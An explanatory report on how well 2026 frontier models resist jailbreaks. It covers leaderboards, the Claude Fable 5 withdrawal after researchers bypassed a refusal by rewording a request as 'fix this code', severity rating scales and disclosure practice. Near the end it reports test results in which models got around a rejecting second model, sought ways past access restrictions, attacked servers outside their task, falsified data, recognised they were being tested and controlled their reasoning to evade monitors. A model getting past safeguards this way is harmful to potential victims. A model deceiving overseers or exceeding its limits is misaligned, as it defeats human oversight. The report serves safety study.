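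Timm and colleagues recommend a layered defense in which developers screen the model's hidden reasoning, use activation probes, and run separate input and output filters that decode common encodings and cover the whole conversation. They also recommend training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and testing jailbreak techniques in combination, since most have little effect on their own.

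Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard, which means that an attacker can jailbreak them with methods that competitors already stop. Passing is less informative, because it shows only that a model resists this set of attacks.

The argument for a shared minimum is that an attacker refused by one company's model can try another, so strong safeguards at one developer do little to prevent misuse if a similarly capable model elsewhere has weaker ones. Gleave adds that developers disagree about what counts as serious. FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered high-severity to one company, which replied that they were not on its roadmap, while another company treated the same kind of result as a top priority.

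FAR.AI left open-weight models off its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models if every American developer adopted the best safeguards.

### One attempt and a hundred

The FAR.AI search estimates how hard it is to find one attack that works across a domain, while Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological safeguard tests on 54 models each, using both single messages and longer conversations. The attacks come from public contests in which people devised them against live models, though an attack adapted to one model may work less well on another. The company keeps the test items private so they stay out of models' training data.

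Three models tested in November 2026 have results for both kinds of weapon:

| Model | Date | Chemical: chance of a break in one attempt | Biological: chance of a break in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attempt on Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely to succeed as one on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as likely in biology. All three models did slightly worse in biology, the domain that looked strongest in FAR.AI's results. These models are newer than those FAR.AI tested, so their filters may differ. The two tests also measure different things, since a filter can let an occasional biological answer through and still prevent any single attack from working on three quarters of requests.

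An attacker can keep trying, so even a 1.4% success rate can make an eventual success likely. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 attempts on Astra's chemical safeguards, this gives 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. On Gemini 4 Neon, an attacker would reach the same 76% after about 24 attempts. Under these assumptions, an attacker needs about four times as many attempts when the success rate is four times lower.

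Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the 1.4% is an average and some requests are probably much easier to get answered than others. Suppose the model never answers 86% of the requests and answers the other 14% one time in ten, which also averages 1.4%. The chance of success after 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request is then about 14%, instead of the 76% expected if attempts were independent. In Best-of-N experiments, success rose much more slowly than independence would imply, which suggests that real attacks fall between these two cases.

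An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. On a real product, bans would cut many of these attempts short. Even if an attacker were certain to break the safeguards on one request, that would fall far short of a universal jailbreak.

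### Successive models from the same developer

Gray Swan's two OpenAI entries have the same date, so they show only the difference between a flagship and a cheaper model. FAR.AI's retests and a monthly index from the security vendor F5 are better sources for tracking changes over time. F5 Labs (2026) scores models on how well they withstand common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with higher scores being better.

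| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's search | None for either |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | F5 index, November 2026 | 98.00, then 91.78 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | F5 index, November 2026 | 93.05, then 92.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's search | None for either |
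| xAI | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's random search | More for Grok 4.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.7 | F5 index, July and November 2026 | 16.25, then 93.31 |

FAR.AI's search found nothing in any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's successive models, so it is too easy a test to show differences between them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in resisting jailbreaks extends to longer tasks, but this is the company's own assessment.

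The newer Anthropic models score slightly lower on the F5 index. The one-point drop for Opus is too small to mean much, because scores can change by more than that between editions. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 93.08 in July and 97.62 in the August edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). The six-point drop from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 is more meaningful because both scores come from the November edition, but it is still modest, and both models remained in the top ten.

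xAI's models changed the most. FAR.AI's red teamer found ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in each of the other four domains. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 also entered the F5 index in last place. Three months later, Grok 4.7 was third. The 77-point rise is far larger than the usual change between editions, though the ranked version of Grok 4.7 ran at a high reasoning setting, which may have helped. FAR.AI had also given the frontier companies an unredacted copy of its findings before publishing them, and xAI may have used it to improve its safeguards.

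Google's progress is the hardest to judge. FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan measured the rate of single breaks for Gemini 4 Neon, and neither result can be converted into the other.

### Whether the gap is closing

Resistance to jailbreaks varied widely between developers in 2025. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a workshop study of ten commercial models, measured attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most models almost never broke the rules when asked plainly, but their results differed sharply under jailbreaks, which succeeded 45% of the time against one DeepSeek model.

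Scores still varied widely in July 2026. F5's scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, although their scores for general ability were fairly close together. FAR.AI's results from that month are consistent with this, as is the tenfold difference in hours that AISI found between two developers.

By November the leading closed developers were closer together on F5's index, mainly because xAI's score jumped with Grok 4.7. That is evidence of catching up on common, known attacks. The evidence would be stronger if Grok 4.7 had also withstood FAR.AI's attack combinations, which easily broke its predecessor. xAI's improvement does not make open-weight models more resistant.

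A developer's ranking also depends on the kind of attack. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest to compromise, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, but Gemini 4 Neon trailed OpenAI's models on chemical and biological misuse. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several messages. The single-prompt and multi-message tests ranked the models differently, and the multi-message attacks succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every model. Most published comparisons rely on single prompts, so a developer can appear to have caught up while its models remain weaker against longer attacks.

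## Jailbreaks of released models and how their severity is rated

FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. A month earlier, a much smaller jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic had withdrawn it from all customers for almost three weeks. The dispute over how much that jailbreak mattered prompted the leading developers to draft common scales for rating jailbreaks.

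### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, along with its less restricted twin Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the White House had learned of it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved soon after.

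Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but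 argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. In a letter, he reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

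### What "fix this code" unlocked

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to her account, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and in new code in which they had planted flaws. After Fable 5 refused, they changed the instruction to "fix this code" and used the models' replies, over several manual steps, to build scripts that tested the patches.

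This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because rewording the request got Fable 5 to do work it had just refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's officials told the government that the incident did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. Anthropic later described it more carefully as a borderline case.

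Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

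That is good evidence about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which made the results easy to check but may have made the flaws easy to find. If the same wording worked on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, the jailbreak would be much more serious. The direct test would be to give such code to Fable 5 with the wording and to Mythos 5 without it, then compare what they find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

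Repairing code can also help attackers, because a model has to find a flaw to fix it, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

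Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described the same pattern a few weeks later, when GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale and UK government experts reported universal cyber jailbreaks found within hours. The government did not withdraw the model, although these findings were much broader than Amazon's, which had drawn a harsher response. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had by then worked to block each reported jailbreak and officials had asked for a staged release beforehand.

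### Why public claims and laboratory results disagree

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed Fable 5's cyber restrictions almost at once. At the end of June, Anthropic still reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both reports can be true, because a single successful bypass need not be universal.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but blocked as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. A wider safety margin leads to more reports of minor jailbreaks because it blocks more harmless requests that people can then unblock.

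The number of people trying also affects how many jailbreak screenshots appear online. If 10,000 people each try one forbidden request with a one in a thousand chance of success, about ten will succeed, even if none of their attacks would work on a second request.

Many public jailbreaks also concern subjects that fall outside the strongest safeguards. Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in games, or bypassing CAPTCHAs, though separate classifiers block some of these. Anthropic doesn't try to stop users from extracting the model's system prompt, which it publishes. AISI's experts similarly found that another model was far quicker to jailbreak on subjects other than biology.

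The word "universal" adds to the confusion, because it can mean that a jailbreak works across many models or across many requests. On 24 July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal technique that works on all flagship models. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim, because a technique can work on every company's model and still unlock only a few subjects.

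No outside tester appears to have confirmed Pliny's technique, and no developer appears to have announced a fix for it. FAR.AI's clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out five days after the claim, but they don't refute it, because FAR.AI's search could have missed a new technique. To check the claim, an outsider would need the prompt, a list of requests that covers a whole domain, and the full answers. Publishing the prompt would also give it to attackers, so even a true claim of this kind is hard to prove in public.

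An older scoring system illustrates the two meanings. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, sets out a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 · BV + 0.15 · BM + 0.3 · RT + 0.3 · FD)

In the formula, BV and BM are the shares of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, RT is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and FD is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that works on every vendor and model at 80% fidelity, but only on one subject, gets an RT of zero under the rules and scores 6.4. One that answers every subject perfectly, but on only one model out of ten and one vendor out of five, scores 6.65. The scores are almost equal, although only the second jailbreak would help an attacker across a whole domain. The formula also does not measure whether the answers are dangerous.

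### Two scales built on capability gain

Anthropic proposed a different kind of scale in July 2026, in consultation with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and sorts them into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

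The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answers are often wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, the score falls.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows it.
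- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester has kept confidential, can score zero.

SecurityBrief UK explains that Anthropic adds the scores to get an initial rating. Graders can raise this rating but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick fix, or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed ones. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy it is to use.

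The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It is inviting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes a striking similarity to Anthropic's draft, although nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped to write it. The four scores have slightly different names and each runs from 0 to 3:

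| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
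| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood. The Forum adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. Developers should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary measures such as usage policies and standard security ratings.

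The two ends of the capability scale use different comparisons, which could give conflicting scores when someone completely jailbreaks a weak model. The model then performs as well as it would without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but it offers nothing that existing tools don't, which suggests a 0. The ceiling rule makes sense only if 0 is the right score, and a later draft could make that explicit.

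### One invented jailbreak at three dates

Suppose a team of testers spends $40,000 on queries and finds a jailbreak for a leading model. The jailbreak lets the model find vulnerabilities in code and, as a separate task, write malware, both as skilfully as it would without safeguards. An expert has to guide it through each task. Three months later, someone posts the jailbreak online with a program that does the guiding. Nine months after that, the developer still hasn't fixed the problem, but anyone can now download another model that does the same work without a jailbreak.

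| Date | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Someone publishes it with the program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| A free model does the same | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the rating were only the sum of the scores, the jailbreak would be rated more serious at the last date, when it is useless, than at the first, when it gives access to something no other tool offers. The Forum's ceiling prevents this by capping the rating when the gain is zero. The floor should also keep the first rating from dropping too far just because the jailbreak is hard to find and use. Most real cases will have scores of 1 or 2, where graders have more room to disagree.

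Capability gain also leaves room for a developer to favour itself, because the rating depends on which other models count as existing tools. Anthropic chose the comparison models for Amazon's jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangerous domains. They also want published criteria and independent experts to hear appeals.

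### What a trend in severity would mean

Both scales measure a jailbreak against the tools available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage. A model that found it today would give them none, because every scanner detects it.

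Average severity could therefore fall for years without any improvement in safeguards. If freely available models catch up with a guarded one, jailbreaking the guarded one gives an attacker little extra, and the jailbreak's rating drops. Severity can also rise while safeguards stay equally strong, if the best guarded model pulls further ahead of free tools. For example, the guarded model might find software flaws up to difficulty level 8 while free tools reach level 6, so a complete jailbreak gives an attacker two extra levels. If the figures a year later are 10 and 7, an equally complete jailbreak gives three extra levels.

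A competitor's poor safeguards can also lower a jailbreak's severity rating. The Forum's baseline includes other language models with fewer safeguards, so if one company sells a capable model that is easy to misuse, jailbreaks of equally capable models from other companies give attackers less additional help and score lower. The lower score correctly reflects what an attacker gains, but it would be a misleading measure of the other companies' safeguards.

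CVSS avoids much of this problem because its base score describes unchanging properties of the flaw. A similar measure for jailbreaks might be how many tasks on a fixed benchmark a model can complete under the jailbreak. OpenAI measured something like this for GPT-5.6 when it tried its best jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Reviewers could also rescore old jailbreaks against a single year's tools. Judging whether resistance has improved since 2022 requires a fixed baseline, though developers still need the moving one to decide what to fix next.

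According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging an incident's severity more by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions, than by the technique used. By that standard, the same jailbreak is more serious in an AI agent that can open customer records than in a chatbot that can only write text.

### From report to fix

How long a jailbreak stays useful depends on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose a skilled group needs two days to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs 18 days to fix it. The group then has a working jailbreak for 18 days out of every 20, or 90% of the time. If stronger safeguards doubled the search time to four days, the share would fall only to 82%. If the developer instead cut its response time to one day, the share would fall to 33%. Real attackers don't report their jailbreaks, so the developer also has to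 notice the attack before it can start on a fix.

No developer appears to publish regular figures on how long it takes to fix jailbreaks, and known cases vary widely. Anthropic deployed a classifier for Amazon's technique within 19 days of the government's order, but may have finished training it sooner, since the relaunch date depended on the government. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

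Developers disagree on how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them for a narrow technique, but it is weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks, which may exploit a basic ability of the model. Anthropic's severity scale lets graders raise the rating of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch.

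Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Users of Google's product can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks can't disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Anthropic's newer HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. Developers may also fear that a written record of a risk could help someone sue them for negligence.

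Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish how long each took to respond. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same system, but it works only if developers choose to take part.

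Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study unreported jailbreaks.

### Use by real attackers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks for hacking.

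These accounts are good evidence that violent and criminal groups consider jailbreaks worth learning, but they do not establish that any group has a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model. A group that needs advice on one faulty weapon can get by with a few answers, possibly from a model with weak safeguards. Having a universal jailbreak rather than a lucky answer matters most for a project with many stages, such as making a chemical weapon.

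Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. The model had been on sale for three days by then, and criminals have no reason to report their methods to the company.

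## Whether resistance has risen with alignment

Developers describe their newest models as both harder to jailbreak and better behaved than the ones before. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model to date, and Astra's system card calls it the most robust. People who work on jailbreaks disagree about whether the two improvements are closely related.

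The most hopeful view is that resistance is catching up with alignment. A model that understands what a request is for and reliably pursues its developer's aims should refuse to help with a weapon, however an attacker words the question. Davies recalls that when he started in the field, people thought slightly smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. OpenAI now comes closest to this catch-up view, though it credits Astra's two improvements to separate training work.

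According to the lag view, resistance will keep trailing because neural networks have a basic weakness to inputs designed to fool them. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave believed something like this for most of a decade. The best experimental support for the view is that Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the published defences they attacked.

The UK AI Security Institute favours the view that resistance depends on how much effort a developer puts into defending a particular domain, and that it is weak evidence of alignment. Davies, who works there, agrees but also expects attackers to keep getting through.

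### Four cases where the views disagree

All three views are consistent with a new model resisting old jailbreak prompts. Cases where alignment and spending do not change together help distinguish the views.

A model has roughly the same alignment whether the user asks about viruses or explosives. If alignment produced resistance, the model should be about as hard to jailbreak on a subject its developer never specially defended as on one the developer did. If spending on defenses produces resistance, the model should be much easier to jailbreak on the neglected subject.

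Switching off the filters removes most of the protection a developer has paid for and leaves the model's own refusals. Those refusals should become harder to bypass with each better-aligned release if resistance rises with alignment, but only when the developer trains the model against jailbreaks if resistance depends on spending.

If the catch-up view is right, greater capability should improve jailbreak resistance, because a more capable model can better recognise a disguised request. The other two views give no reason to expect much improvement.

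Testing the views on open-weight models requires attacks that use only prompts, because anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals by further training, however well aligned the model was to begin with. A well-aligned open model should withstand prompt-only attacks about as well as a closed model with its filters off.

| Case | Catch-up view | Lag view | Spending view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended domains | Nearly as hard as defended ones | Breakable, like defended ones | Far easier than defended ones |
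| Model with its filters off | Improves as alignment improves | Stays weak | Improves only if trained against attacks |
| More capable models | More resistant | Little or no better | Little or no better, for equal effort |
| Open weights, prompts only | Resistant if well aligned | Weak | Weak unless the developer invests |

### Undefended domains and open weights

The difference in resistance between domains is the best evidence against the catch-up view. AISI's experts took about thirty times as long to jailbreak one model on biological misuse as on other harmful requests, and a single model can't be thirty times better aligned on one subject than on another. FAR.AI found a similar split in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which resisted jailbreaks in biology but not in chemistry.

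In his Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave offers a fairly mundane explanation, guessing that chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks were never a top priority for some companies. Defending another domain requires a new dataset and perhaps chemists to check it, and a small safety team may not get round to that. He expects models to be even weaker on subjects FAR.AI didn't test, because it chose the domains that developers had tried hardest to defend.

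However, FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any of the five subjects it covered. Resistance may have spread from heavily defended subjects to the rest, or Anthropic and OpenAI may have built defenses for all five. A better test would use a subject that a developer forbids but has never trained its model or filters to handle, though outsiders rarely know which subjects those are.

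FAR.AI has always broken open-weight models within a few hours, which also fits the spending view. Some of that weakness is unavoidable because attackers have more access to these models, but Gleave thinks their developers could make prompt attacks harder just by adopting the refusal training that closed developers already use. FAR.AI's times don't come with a measure of how well these models behave when nobody is attacking them, so they are weaker evidence against the catch-up view than the gap between domains is.

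Gleave thinks the most promising short-term protection for open models is removing dangerous material from the pretraining data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. This would work even on a badly aligned model. Developers have been slow to adopt the method because pretraining is by far the most expensive stage and they don't like to change a process that works. FAR.AI is preparing to test it on near-copies of one of Nvidia's smaller models, at roughly $100,000 a run.

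### Capability and robustness

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether smarter models resist attacks better, using a curated set of attacks from the contest for AI agents that it ran with Gray Swan in 2025. It compared the attacks' average success rate on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.097.

The R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31, and Davies points out that it is positive, so the more capable models did tend to be a little harder to attack. But the effect was very small next to the fortyfold difference in expert hours between two systems released six months apart.

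That estimate is imprecise. If the comparison covers 19 models, the number on which the contest's organisers retested the strongest attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. That range includes zero, and at its upper end capability would account for nearly half the variation.

Pooling several developers' models can also mislead. For example, company A's three models might score 50, 60 and 70 on GPQA and withstand 80%, 85% and 90% of attacks. Company B spends less on defence, and its models score 70, 80 and 90 and withstand 50%, 55% and 60%. Robustness rises with capability within each company, but the correlation across all six models is −0.58. Pooling can also make the correlation look too positive if the richest companies build both the most capable models and the best defences.

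Capability can even hurt, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, if a model becomes able to read codes that its monitor can't.

The contest data are good evidence that models don't become resistant just by getting smarter. They provide almost no evidence about alignment, because GPQA measures scientific knowledge, and a model can know a lot of chemistry without reliably pursuing anyone's intentions. Davies himself calls the benchmark flawed. Most of the contest's attacks were prompt injections against agents, so the correlation might be different for universal jailbreaks.

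### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Two OpenAI releases less than two months apart allow a more direct comparison, because the company tested both the models' own refusals and their behaviour when nobody was attacking them.

GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected than GPT-5.5 but, on at least one measure, less aligned. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around the model, but the model alone resisted attackers only about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls that result directional because it was still changing the test. In agentic coding tasks, Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, sometimes taking actions that nobody had requested, though the absolute rates were low.

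For Astra, OpenAI says it put more of its effort into the model itself. The results appear in a test that uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and no filters. This table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
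| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The first two columns show that GPT-5.6 Sol's own resistance was not generally higher than GPT-5.5's. Sol did better on severe violence, worse on high-risk biology and about the same elsewhere.

Astra's gains are probably smaller than they look, because the prompts target earlier GPT models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each independently refuses 80% of all possible prompts. On a test made up only of prompts that beat the older model, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 80%. The biology rows look a lot like this. The cyber row is less affected because Sol already refused 59% of those prompts, so the rise to 91.5%, which cut the share of successful attacks from 41% to 8.5%, is more trustworthy.

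Astra also improved against attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI did not train Astra against these attackers and describes them as quite different from the ones it used in training, so this improvement is better evidence that the new resistance generalises.

Astra achieved this while still answering most harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests without jailbreaks, it safely handled 99.8% of severe misuse requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, and answered 97.8% of harmless requests, down from 98.9%. Luna's scores may be due more to caution, as OpenAI notes that this smaller model also tends to refuse legitimate requests.

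### How Astra behaves when nobody attacks it

OpenAI's alignment tests moved in the same direction as its jailbreak tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had rejected a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy server instead of the hacking task it had been given | 55.4% | 0% |
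| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, under the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after training Astra, so the model can't have learned their answers. The decoy test stems from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. For the coding comparison, OpenAI replayed old internal tasks with each model and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. Astra did worse than Sol in one respect, searching for credentials more often.

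Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one effort setting and in about half at the highest. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

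AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So it follows a stated limit much better than an implied one. AISI also reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is in tension with the claim that it is the best aligned of them.

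Astra's reasoning has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI measures how well a model can control its written reasoning on request, for instance by alternating capital and small letters without mentioning the rule. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control can also leave incriminating content out of its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that misbehaves less often but hides its misbehavior better as the "scary combination".

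If Astra really is better aligned, its release fits the catch-up view and the spending view equally well. OpenAI credits the jailbreak results to new robustness training, and the better behaviour to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how the model's work is graded. It could have done one without the other, and more or less did with GPT-5.6.

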